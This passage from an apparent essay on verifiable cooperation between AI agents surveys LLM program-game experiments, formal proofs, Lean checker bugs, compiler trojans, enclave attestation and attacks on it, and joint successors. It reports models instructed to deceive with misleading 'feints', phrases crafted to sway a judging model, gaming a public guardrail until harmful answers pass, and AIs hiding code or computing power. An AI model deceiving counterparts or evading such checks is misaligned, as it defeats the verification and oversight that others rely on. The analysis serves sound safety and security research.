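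These scores are now mainly of historical interest. By 2026, AI agents could do the much harder task of writing long machine-checked proofs about programs of this general kind, as they did for Duclaux and colleagues. But a better score on the same test would still leave two problems. First, the test covers how a delegate responds to an unconditional cooperator, while an AI needs to know how it will respond to the AI's own delegate. Second, none of the 239 strategies was written to fool a reader. A model that scores 88% misjudges about 29 of them. That error rate is tolerable if the strategies it meets are a random sample, but an opponent that knows which 29 it misjudges can send one of those every time.

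In their second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, both copies submitted a program for a ten-round game after seeing the other's program from the previous stage. One game was the prisoner's dilemma. In the other, two players collect coloured coins on a grid, and a player who takes a coin of the other's colour gains one point while the other loses two. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive wherever it helped.

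The deceivers made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they made much use of feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead. They took some points from the cooperative copies but did not substantially outscore their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler from stage to stage as the copies settled on variants of tit for tat. In both games, the programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that, because the copies had begun adapting to what they had seen in earlier stages.

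The researchers then simulated a population in which the types that earn more become more common. In the coin game, the plain score-maximisers drove out both other types. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators was stable, and so was a population of deceivers.

These results again come from repeated play, which makes them less relevant to Hotz's one-shot deal. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also left open whether programs that models write can meet a machine-checked standard of safety. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes some progress since then, a formal treatment of these games in Lean with an automated pipeline that writes proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs. Proofs about ordinary Python code that a model writes freely may be much harder to produce.

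### Delegates written in plain English

One commenter on the debate suggested another tournament in which people would describe their strategies in English and a language model would work out what each strategy does. Glass (2026) ran a similar experiment in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. He dropped code partly because he thinks formally verifying an opponent's arbitrary program is hopeless in practice. That is true of a hostile program but matters less for Nesov's purposes, because a party that wants a deal has reason to write a program that is easy to verify. Glass's other reason is more persuasive. If an AI is going to read the program and act on a summary of what it does, the players might as well submit the summary.

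In his game, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally with the other player or keeps them all. Each player's strategy is a short document. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both documents and decides which choice the dictator's document requires. Every strategy plays both roles against every other strategy and against a copy of itself.

Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the last, and values an amount *v* at ln(1 + *v*). A dictator that takes everything gets ln 61, or 4.11, and one that shares gets ln 31, or 3.43, as does the recipient. Sharing therefore costs the dictator 0.68 and brings the recipient about five times as much. With nine strategies, a player's total score is

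37.0 − 0.68 × (number it shares with) + 3.43 × (number that share with it).

The counts below include each strategy's dealings with its own copy:

| Strategy | When it shares | Shares with | Number that share with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | If the recipient would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | If the recipient cooperates but is not too generous to exploiters | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
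| **Chivalry** | If the recipient would share with someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | If the recipient follows norms of reciprocity | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
| **Anti-exploiter** | If the recipient seems kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| **Universalizability** | If copies of the recipient would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| **Intelligence** | If the recipient's decisions depend on whom it faces | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
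| **Generous** | Always | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| **Selfish** | Never | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

All seven conditional strategies beat both unconditional ones. Selfish does worst because only Generous shares with it. These results assume that 60 units are worth less than twice as much as 30. If they were worth exactly twice as much, sharing would create no surplus, and Glass finds that the advantage of cooperation disappears.

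Two readable and well-meaning delegates can still come into conflict. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous, on the grounds that generosity to exploiters keeps them going. Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from Generous. So these two take from each other, although both reward cooperators and punish exploiters. Glass also simulated populations in which the better-paid strategies spread, and found that under strong selection either norm can take over and nearly eliminate the other. The coalition's norm won from about 80% of random starting points. The two outcomes are almost equally good for everyone, so the conflict between them is pure waste. Glass suggests that players who could share in any proportion would waste much less, because they could express disapproval by giving a little less instead of nothing.

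### Why misreading replaces the missing proof

When DUPOC can't find a proof, it defects, and at worst it misses out on a good partner. A language model always gives an answer, so it has no equivalent of a failed search. It needs no formal language and, unlike CliqueBot, recognises a cooperative strategy in any wording. But it can mistakenly take from a strategy that would have shared, or share with one that would have taken, so a delegate that relies on it can be exploited. By Glass's estimate, a strategy loses about five times as much when others misread it as when it wrongly shares with someone else, which is another reason to write strategies clearly.

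The model also settles questions that the documents leave open. When Mirror meets its own copy, each will share if the other would, so it is equally consistent for both to share or both to take. FairBots need Löb's theorem or a small chance of blind cooperation to resolve this circularity. Claude Opus 4.6 chose sharing when it considered two Mirrors, reasoning that a strategy of this kind is cooperative by nature. Glass thinks Mirror's author would have wanted this, and he is probably right. But nothing in the text requires it, so an AI that submits Mirror is relying on the disposition of the model that reads it.

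Different models mostly agree. Glass had two more models judge all 81 pairings. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 pairings, and Claude Fable 5 gave the same answer as Opus in 78. Every disagreement was about a borderline case, such as whether Anti-exploiter is too generous to exploiters. In eight pairings, Fable's safety filters wrongly flagged Chivalry's document as a cybersecurity risk and blocked it, so an older model judged those pairings instead.

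Agreement among models is only partly reassuring, because they might all make the same mistake. The nine documents total about 500 words, and Glass's rules forbade secret signals between strategies. A hostile principal could write a document that seems fair to a person but contains phrases chosen to sway the model. Glass acknowledges that the game would change if strategies misrepresented themselves.

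Plain English also makes the model itself the shared institution. Anyone can settle a dispute about what a program does by running it, but what one of Glass's documents does depends entirely on how the model interprets it. The model is opaque, so two AIs that use it have replaced the problem of trusting each other's networks with the problem of trusting a third.

### Mediators, contracts and reputations

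Submitting a readable strategy is one way to get self-interested agents to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared four others, using six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. The models made more than 50,000 decisions across four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

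Two of the mechanisms rely on players' past behavior. In *repetition*, the same players meet repeatedly. In *reputation*, they change partners after every round but can see how each new partner has behaved. The other two rely on binding arrangements that the players themselves propose and vote on.

A *mediator* is a published plan that acts for any player who delegates to it. Of the four mechanisms, it is the closest to Nesov's idea. In the computing-time example, a good mediator would cooperate for both AIs if both delegate, and defect for an AI if only that one delegates. An AI then never does worse by delegating. If the other AI delegates, it gets 2 by delegating too and 0 or less by acting for itself. If the other AI doesn't delegate, the mediator defects, which is the best move anyway.

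A *contract* changes the payoffs by adding payments between the players. Suppose a defector has to pay the other AI *f*. Defecting on a cooperator then brings 3 − *f* instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector brings *f* − 1 instead of −1. If both defect, the payments cancel out. When *f* is more than 1, each AI does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

Tewolde and colleagues scaled the results so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population in which users switch to the models that earn more:

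| Mechanism | Average score | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with a longer trail of past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation if the game is likely enough to continue and reputations include the longer trail. The differences therefore reflect how well these particular models use them. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, sometimes recognised that delegating was its best move but still chose at random to stay unpredictable. It scored only 0.24 with a mediator, while the three best models scored about 0.86. The most surprising results were for reputation, where more information made cooperation rarer and models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with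 one who had no record.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) adds a fifth mechanism, which tells each model how similar its partner is to itself. Eight of nine models defected practically every time in a single-round prisoner's dilemma without this information. When given a similarity score, six of them fully defected at 0% and fully cooperated at 100%, switching somewhere between 60% and 80%. With scores calculated from the models' actual answers to questions about morality or personality, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. This is slightly more than models achieved with mediators in the earlier study, though that study used different models.

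The same experiments show how easily models can trust the wrong evidence. Kundu and colleagues told some models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which can't predict how a partner will act. Only two of the five models tested this way mostly discounted such scores. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were among the others, and cooperated on the basis of the random scores. A principal that let such a model choose its partners could lose a lot to anyone able to present a high score.

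### What the experiments take for granted

Strategies in Glass's game are both readable and binding, so his results don't isolate the value of being readable, as he suggests they do. He argues that a mediator commits itself to a plan, whereas his language model commits to nothing and merely carries out what the players wrote. He infers that models may defect in one-shot games largely because they can't read their opponents' policies. But when the model carries out what the players wrote, the players are committed to it. A player who wrote that it would share can't take the 60 units when its turn comes, because the model makes the decision. Glass himself notes that his game offers no point at which to deviate unobserved.

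In the other experiments with delegates, the submitted text was also certain to be the text that ran, and its result was certain to count. The tournament software ran exactly the programs that contestants had sent in and awarded points for their moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's programs played the games themselves, and the models that wrote them could not overrule a move. In the study by Tewolde and colleagues, mediators acted and contracts paid out automatically.

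The first row of the table is probably the best available hint of what would happen without that certainty. A principal that can ignore its delegate's verdict faces an ordinary one-shot choice between cooperating and defecting, and recent models told to maximise their own points nearly always defect in that situation. A model might choose differently if it has agreed to the verdict. Researchers could test this by letting two delegates agree on a swap and then asking each model whether to hand over its keys.

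## Checking shared code and proving that it is what runs

Two AIs making a real deal have to find out for themselves what their shared program does and whether the machine they rely on is running it, which the players in the delegate experiments did not have to do.

Suppose two opaque AIs, Alpha and Beta, want to share 1,000 hours on a computing cluster. They agree on a short program that holds the access codes to the cluster and does the following:

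1. It accepts a deposit of credits from each AI until noon.
2. If only one AI has paid by then, it returns that AI's deposit.
3. If both have paid, it passes the deposits on to the cluster's owner and divides the hours in proportion to them. It rounds Alpha's share down to a whole number of hours and gives Beta the rest.

Alpha deposits 60 credits and gets 600 hours, and Beta deposits 40 credits and gets 400. Beta's developer owns the machine that will run the program, so Alpha has good reason to be careful.

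### Specification, proof and checker

If Alpha tried the program with only a few deposits, most cases would go unchecked, because there are a trillion possible pairs if each deposit can be any whole number up to a million. Formal verification covers them all at once. It starts with a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must do. Here, the specification could require that the two shares add up to 1,000 hours and that each share is within one hour of its owner's exact proportion.

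The mathematical part of the proof is short. Let Alpha deposit *a* credits and Beta *b*. Rounding down gives Alpha the whole number *h* for which

*h* ≤ 1,000*a*/(*a* + *b*) < *h* + 1,

so Alpha gets less than one hour below its exact proportion. Beta gets 1,000 − *h*, so the shares add up to 1,000, and Beta gains exactly the fraction of an hour that Alpha loses. A full proof also has to establish that the program's code really computes *h* on the machine in question, which takes far more work than the algebra.

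Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, because a checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes controlling advanced AI by requiring mathematical proofs that it is safe, and mentions Metamath, a proof language with a checker only 300 lines long. As with DUPOC, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Alpha can check and accept one from Beta even if it expects Beta to cheat, whereas it could rely on a signed promise only if it trusted Beta.

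George Necula developed this idea in the 1990s and called it *proof-carrying code*. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program meets a published safety policy, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. The recipient doesn't have to know the supplier, consult a third party or analyse the program. If someone alters the program on the way, the check will usually fail, and if it passes, the altered program still meets the policy.

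The recipient still has to trust the specification and the checker, which engineers call the *trusted computing base*. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system with fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code. Alpha and Beta could each read that much code, or write their own checker, without understanding each other's weights.

### The falling cost of proofs

Until recently, proving things about real software took too much work for most purposes. The seL4 operating system kernel, the best-known success, took 20 person-years to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. The proofs are 180 million lines long (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), but the checker verifies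 them, so nobody has to read them.

The seL4 proof establishes that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the newer proofs, which cover 239 test programs built from the libraries. They establish only that each program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 MB. They assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and mathematical models of Linux and of one type of processor. A proof like this would assure Alpha that the sharing program won't crash, but it wouldn't rule out a program that gives Beta all 1,000 hours.

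A project at Google comes closer to what Alpha needs. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean checked. The proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that readers must inspect or trust. Alpha and Beta's program is tiny by comparison, so verifying it should now take very little effort.

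### When the checker is wrong

A checker can have bugs, and a party that wants to cheat has a reason to look for them. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to a missing check in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every proof. The bug made it possible to prove a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that an unfair program is fair. A slightly outdated version of an independent checker also accepted the disproof, because of a second, unrelated bug.

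Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report, and they have since begun to verify the checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a checker called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof assumes that a standard set theory is consistent, and Gödel's result makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain a bug, so Lean also comes with a version in a different programming language, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in both.

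*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that the supervisor of that work had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. This is less reassuring for Alpha, because Beta's developer might well ask Beta to. Alpha would be wise to run several checkers by different authors and keep them up to date.

### What a valid proof can miss

Even a perfect checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be what readers think it is. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis wrote a version of the conjecture that uses this subtraction instead of requiring exact equality.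 The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy this version for every even number from 6 upwards, and six different checks accepted the proof.

Beta could set the same trap in the specification of the sharing program. Suppose it requires that "the hours given out, minus 1,000, equal 0". This seems to require giving out exactly 1,000 hours, but a program that gives out 400 and keeps 600 also meets it, because 400 − 1,000 is 0 in this arithmetic. The easiest protection is to try the specification on concrete cases. Putting in the number 20, for example, is enough to show that Karazoupis's version of the conjecture is wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for readers of such proofs, also advises testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that in many cases nobody has done so systematically.

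A specification can also be correct but incomplete. The one Alpha considered above covers only the case in which both AIs pay, so a program that keeps Alpha's deposit when Beta never pays would still meet it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the bottleneck. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to list the properties they have proved. Such a list would help Alpha notice that refunds are missing.

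Other weaknesses are in code that the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a Claude agent's attack on a file-compression program whose central routines had a machine-checked proof. In 105 million runs on damaged and hostile files, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own code. But nobody had verified the part that opens archives, and a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes could crash it. The agent also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. For the sharing program, the corresponding weak points are the operating system and the code that reads the deposit messages.

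Alpha and Beta may also agree on every symbol in the specification but interpret it differently. An "hour" could be an hour on the cluster's fastest machines or on its slowest, and "noon" depends on which clock they use. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) studied how AI translates mathematical texts from ordinary language into Lean. They proved that resolving the ambiguities in such texts is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program ever finishes. They also found cases where an AI's Lean proof did not match the written argument.

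Alpha and Beta can avoid translation by negotiating over the formal text directly. They still have to connect its terms to the world, which may be hard for two AIs with very different concepts. They could point to examples, such as a particular machine and a particular clock. Each example would rule out some misunderstandings, but no finite number could rule out all of them. Human contracts have the same problem, but a court can decide afterwards what the parties must have meant.

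Finally, Alpha learns no more about Beta's plans from a proof about the program than it would from a delegate's code. Alpha may be certain of its 600 hours without knowing whether Beta will use the other 400 to attack it. Alpha can't simply extend the proof to Beta itself. Even Tegmark and Omohundro, who are optimistic about proofs, expect that provably safe systems will generally not be neural networks, because networks seem too messy to verify easily. Alpha should therefore agree only to a division it would accept no matter what Beta intends.

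### A compiler that cheats

So far, Alpha has examined a text. A processor doesn't run that text but machine code, which another program, the *compiler*, produces from it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" how a compiler can deceive everyone who uses it. Against the sharing program, the attack would go like this:

1. Beta changes the source code of a popular compiler. Whenever the compiler recognises the sharing program, it now adds a hidden rule that gives Beta all the hours.
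2. Beta makes a second change, so that the compiler also recognises its own source code and adds both changes whenever someone compiles it.
3. Beta compiles this version once, distributes the result and restores the original source code.

Anyone who reads the source code of the sharing program or the compiler now finds nothing wrong. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source doesn't help, because the infected compiler produces another infected compiler.

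David A. Wheeler developed a test for this, *diverse double-compiling*, which uses a second compiler of unrelated origin. Alpha first uses the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's clean source code. The result should behave as that source code prescribes, but its machine code will differ from the suspect compiler's because another compiler produced it. Alpha then uses this result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler contains no trap, its machine code will match the new machine code bit for bit. A mismatch means something is wrong. The test misses a trap only if the second compiler contains a matching one, and it requires compilers that always produce the same output from the same source.

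Alpha can also bypass the compiler by proving things about the machine code itself, as the projects on the 123 libraries and on Signal did. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the whole run of a Linux program on x86, a very widely used type of processor. Leip believes it is the first of its kind and notes that such a proof holds even if the compiler has bugs. It therefore also protects against Thompson's trap, which is a bug that somebody put in the compiler on purpose. The proof checker needs the same protection, and the one described in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* was kept small enough for people to examine in machine language.

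These proofs still depend on the processor and the operating system matching their mathematical models. A chip can also contain a trap, which no proof about the code would reveal.

### Attestation, step by step

Alpha now knows what a certain piece of machine code does, but Beta's developer controls the computer that is supposed to run it. *Attestation* is evidence, usually signed by hardware, that a particular program is running on a particular machine. It relies on an *enclave*, an area that the processor seals off so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what is inside. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the basic procedure. With some common precautions added, it works as follows for the sharing program:

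1. Alpha computes a *hash* of the agreed machine code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It also sends the machine a random number.
2. Beta's developer loads the program into an enclave, and the processor computes the hash of what it has loaded.
3. Inside the enclave, the program creates a public key, with which anyone can encrypt messages to it, and a private key that only it can use to read them.
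4. The processor signs a document that contains the hash, the public key and Alpha's random number.
5. Alpha checks that the signature traces back to the chip's maker, that the hash matches its own, and that the random number is the one it sent. The last check rules out an old document.
6. Alpha encrypts its deposit with the public key and sends it.
7. After the program has divided the hours, the processor signs a second document with a hash of the deposits and the result.

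Beta can make the same checks. Jin and colleagues tested their own system by altering the code, the signed document or the output, and the check caught all 210 attempts. Producing a document took about a tenth of a second, and checking one took five milliseconds. Their AI agents took 25% to 38% longer to respond inside the enclave. Running them there required a machine that cost 19 cents an hour, about 18 times the price of a typical machine that can run such agents without an enclave. The delay and expense hardly matter for a program that divides a few numbers.

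Sealing off a whole AI is harder. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) report in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that Intel and AMD processors can protect entire virtual machines, and that Nvidia's H100 extends this protection to the graphics chips that run large models. But an AI agent also depends on stored memories, outside tools and messages from other agents, which may lie outside the sealed area. The researchers found no established system that secures all these parts together.

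### Vouching for secret code

Alpha needs the program's code to compute the hash. It has the code for a program both sides wrote together, but Beta may want to keep other code secret. Suppose each AI sends a delegate to decide how much to deposit, and Beta's delegate contains Beta's private estimate of what an hour is worth. Alpha wants to be sure that this delegate will never withdraw an offer.

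They can use an *auditor*, a public program that runs in an enclave and takes the secret code as its input. Both AIs read the auditor's code and confirm by attestation that it is running. The auditor examines the delegate, reveals only its verdict and then runs the same code it examined. If Beta attaches a proof that its delegate never withdraws an offer, the auditor needs little more than a proof checker. Alpha learns that the delegate has this property without seeing its code. This is close to the sealed arena that Nesov proposed, but here both sides can also check what the arena is running.

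Jin and colleagues built something similar for AI agents. Their public program surrounds a developer's secret agent and passes its output through a *guardrail*, software meant to catch unsafe or false answers. Users get a signed document as evidence that the guardrail ran, while the developer's instructions to the agent stay private. Jin and colleagues also cite "attestable audits" by Schnabl and colleagues, which let users confirm that the model they are talking to has passed a security audit.

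Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. One of the guardrails they used caught only 54% of unsafe cases in their tests. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can keep testing harmful answers until some get through. If the surrounding program has a flaw, the secret agent might run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail altogether.

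An auditor that only tests Beta's delegate would have similar weaknesses and would miss a well-made backdoor. An auditor that checks a proof would do much better, but only for the properties in the specification.

### Broken enclaves and the makers of chips

Attestation can be trusted only if the keys behind it stay secret. Someone who extracts such a key can sign a document stating that a program runs in an enclave when it actually runs on an ordinary computer, whose owner can read the deposits and change the result.

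Researchers disclosed two practical attacks on enclaves in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both require a small device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. The processor encrypts an enclave's memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. In TEE.fail, the attacker records the memory traffic and works out secrets from the repetitions. In Battering RAM, the attacker makes several addresses lead to the same physical location and exploits the overlap. The weakness is in the processor's memory-encryption hardware, so only new hardware can remove it.

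*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack in which researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's Milan server chips. They first exploited a flaw in how the chip decrypts its internal software, which let them run their own code on its security processor. A second flaw let them read the secret, which is the seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. With the seed, an attacker can forge an attestation that the chip has all the latest security updates.

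Alpha is in a weak position here because Beta's developer owns the machine and can attach anything to it. A well-guarded commercial data centre would be safer, and *TEE Anchor* proposes adding an organisation's endorsement to the chip's signature. Alpha then has to trust that organisation as well.

It also has to trust the chip's maker. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), users of AMD's enclaves assume that AMD has not hidden a backdoor in the silicon, that it keeps its root keys safe and issues genuine certificates, and that the software on its security processor has no exploitable flaw. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, the company to be trusted was Amazon, whose cloud service measured the code and protected the keys.

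Intel or AMD is probably neutral enough for two companies that want to share a computing cluster. Two superintelligent AIs dividing up the world could hardly rely on either chipmaker, because it would be among the things they are dividing. They could run the program on chips from several makers and accept a result only if every chip produces it, or they could build hardware together. Using several makers makes the result harder to falsify but secrets easier to steal, since a thief only has to break the weakest chip.

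*AMD SEV-SNP* notes that a genuine attestation shows which code the chip loaded, but not whether that code is correct. If Beta uses a bug to take over the sharing program after it has started, the hash in the attestation stays the same. Alpha therefore needs the proof about the code as well as the attestation.

### Proofs that a program ran

Cryptography offers a way to avoid relying on the chip maker's word. A *succinct proof* shows that a given program, run on a given input, produced a given output, and checking it usually takes much less work than running the program again. The proof is *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing else to the checker, including any secret inputs.

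The method turns a run of the program into equations. For the sharing program, the most important one is

1,000*a* = *h*(*a* + *b*) + *r*,

where the remainder *r* is at least 0 and less than *a* + *b*. With deposits of 60 and 40, this becomes 60,000 = 600 × 100 + 0. A longer program leads to millions of equations. The party that ran the program, known as the prover, encodes the record of the run in polynomials, in such a way that a false record makes two polynomials differ that ought to be identical. It publishes a hash that commits it to these polynomials, and the checker compares them at a random point.

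Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is a million and there are 2¹²⁸ points to choose from, the chance that a false claim passes the comparison is less than 1 in 10³². In practice, the prover derives the random point from a hash of its commitment, so the two sides don't have to exchange messages.

This is practical for a program that divides a few numbers. It is less practical for large neural networks, because producing the proof takes far more computation than running the network. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. Later systems are probably faster, but in 2026 Jin and colleagues still called such proofs prohibitive and presented enclaves as the efficient alternative. Alpha and Beta could use succinct proofs for their shared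 program, but probably not for themselves.

These proofs also don't protect the inputs from whoever runs the program. If Beta's developer runs it, the developer sees Alpha's deposit and can tell Beta before Beta chooses its own. The developer could also run the program a hundred times with different deposits for Beta and present the proof of the run that turned out best for Beta. To prevent this, each AI can first send the other a hash of its deposit combined with a long, secret random number. The hash fixes the amount without revealing it. Without the random number, Beta could find Alpha's deposit by hashing every amount up to a million and checking which hash matches.

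A *blockchain* is another possibility. Many computers run the same program and agree on the result, so no single owner can change it or switch it off. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, treat all three technologies as kinds of "trusted computer". For the sharing program, they compare as follows:

| | What Alpha has to trust | Who can see the deposits | Main drawback |
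|---|---|---|---|
| **Enclave** | The chip's maker and whoever guards the machine | Nobody, unless the enclave fails | Physical attacks and flaws in the chip |
| **Succinct proof** | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | Whoever runs the program | The cost for large models |
| **Blockchain** | That enough of the computers are honest | Usually everyone | Many computers repeat the same work |

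None of them can establish facts about the outside world. If the program has to refund Alpha when the cluster breaks down, it needs a report of the breakdown. Allen and colleagues note that a trusted computer can guarantee which website a report came from, but not that the report is true.

### Code that runs somewhere else

Evidence that one program is running doesn't show that it is the only one. Suppose Beta promises to use its 400 hours, and all its other computing power, only for medical research, and shows Alpha an attested research program. Beta may be using a second machine to plan an attack, and neither the attestation nor complete logs from the first machine would reveal it. To rule out other programs, Alpha has to know how much computing power Beta has in total.

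One proposal is to time the machine's response, as Arvind Seshadri and colleagues suggested for small embedded devices in 2004. Alpha sends a random number and has the machine compute a checksum of its whole memory, reading the memory in an order that depends on that number. If Beta has hidden other code in part of the memory, the machine has to fake the contents of that part, so it needs an extra step at every read to check whether it has reached the hidden code. If an unmodified machine takes 10 seconds and the extra step slows each read by 10%, the altered machine answers a second late.

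This works only if Alpha knows exactly how fast the machine is and the fastest way to compute the checksum. If Beta has secretly installed a processor that is 10% faster, its answer arrives practically on time. Beta could also forward the question to a second machine with clean memory, if the connection is quick enough. Alpha could rule out both tricks for a simple device on an inspector's desk, but not for an AI that may have designed its own chips or found a better algorithm.

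Another proposal is to use up the spare computing power. Suppose Beta's machines can do 100 units of work per second and the research program needs 40. Alpha makes Beta use the other 60 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding inputs whose hash starts with a certain number of zeros. If Beta solves the puzzles at the full rate and the research program keeps running, no computing power should be left for an attack.

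Small errors undermine the arrangement. If Beta's machines can really do 105 units, it has 5 to use as it likes. If it finds a way to solve the puzzles with 10% less work, it gains another 6. The test also wastes 60% of the machines' capacity on puzzles for as long as the promise lasts.

A somewhat more robust method is for Alpha to fill all of the machine's spare memory with random data and later ask for pieces of it without warning. Random data can't be compressed, so Beta can't free any space that way. But Beta can still add a memory chip that Alpha doesn't know about.

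All of these tests depend on an accurate inventory of Beta's hardware, which the tests can't provide. Inspectors could compile one from chip sales, electricity use and visits to data centres. That might work between two companies with a few large sites. It would be much less reliable against an AI that can rent computers under false names, because the AI could run other code on a single server that inspectors overlooked.

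To get its 600 hours, Alpha only needs to know that no other program can open the deposits or use the access codes, which depends on who controls them. It doesn't need to rule out all other code. Promises not to do something, such as not to train a stronger model or not to keep a copy of a secret, are much harder to verify. Training a model takes a lot of computing power, which inspectors might notice. Keeping a copy of a secret takes almost none, so even a test that used nearly all of Beta's computing power would not reveal it.

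## Building a joint successor

Alpha can't rule out that Beta has kept a copy of a secret or is running other code on a server the inspectors overlooked. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had designed an early form of digital money, suggested a way to make Beta's promises about such things matter much less. The two AIs design a new agent together, called their *joint successor*, then hand it everything they own and shut down.

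### From trading to merging

*trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) starts with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on *agency costs* for as long as the merged company exists. These are the losses when the people who run a company pursue their own interests instead of the owners'.

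Dai thought AIs that cannot read each other could jointly build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their *utility functions*. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. The AIs would only have to check the new AI once, during its construction, which Dai expected to be much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running. If so, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single one.

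Tim Freeman proposed something similar on the same mailing list, as a way for one AI to prove to another what its source code is. The first AI agrees to let a new machine replace it. Both AIs monitor the construction and check that the new machine runs that code. The first AI then gives the machine all its resources and shuts down.

In 2009, Dai pointed out that a merger needs only one change to this procedure, which is that the second AI also hands over its resources and shuts down. He called the technology behind both *secure joint construction*. A merger has four steps:

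1. The AIs bargain until they agree on a design.
2. They build the successor in a place where both can watch the whole process.
3. Each transfers all its resources, such as computers, money, access keys and information.
4. Both original AIs shut down.

Dai conjectured that AIs could reach exactly the same agreements by merging as by proving their source code to each other. AIs that knew each other's code would probably all adopt the same decision procedure, and several machines running the same procedure amount to a single machine in several places.

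One participant in the discussion asked what a merger changes, since two interacting AIs are already a single process spread over two machines. Dai answered that before the merger, each AI's code controls its own resources, while afterwards, code that both have accepted controls all of them. It is as if two people had programmed a robot, given it their property and died.

A joint successor runs on a single machine, so it also avoids a problem with communicating over a connection. Two AIs on separate machines have to confirm to each other that their exchange of proofs succeeded, but whoever sends the last message can't know that it arrived. An AI could exploit this by cutting the connection when its partner is ready to cooperate and it is not. Dai worked out an exchange of random signals that would force a cheat to guess the right moment.

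### The merger game and the source-swapping game

Two other participants turned Dai's conjecture into a theorem about games with two players. The source-swapping game is another name for the program game.

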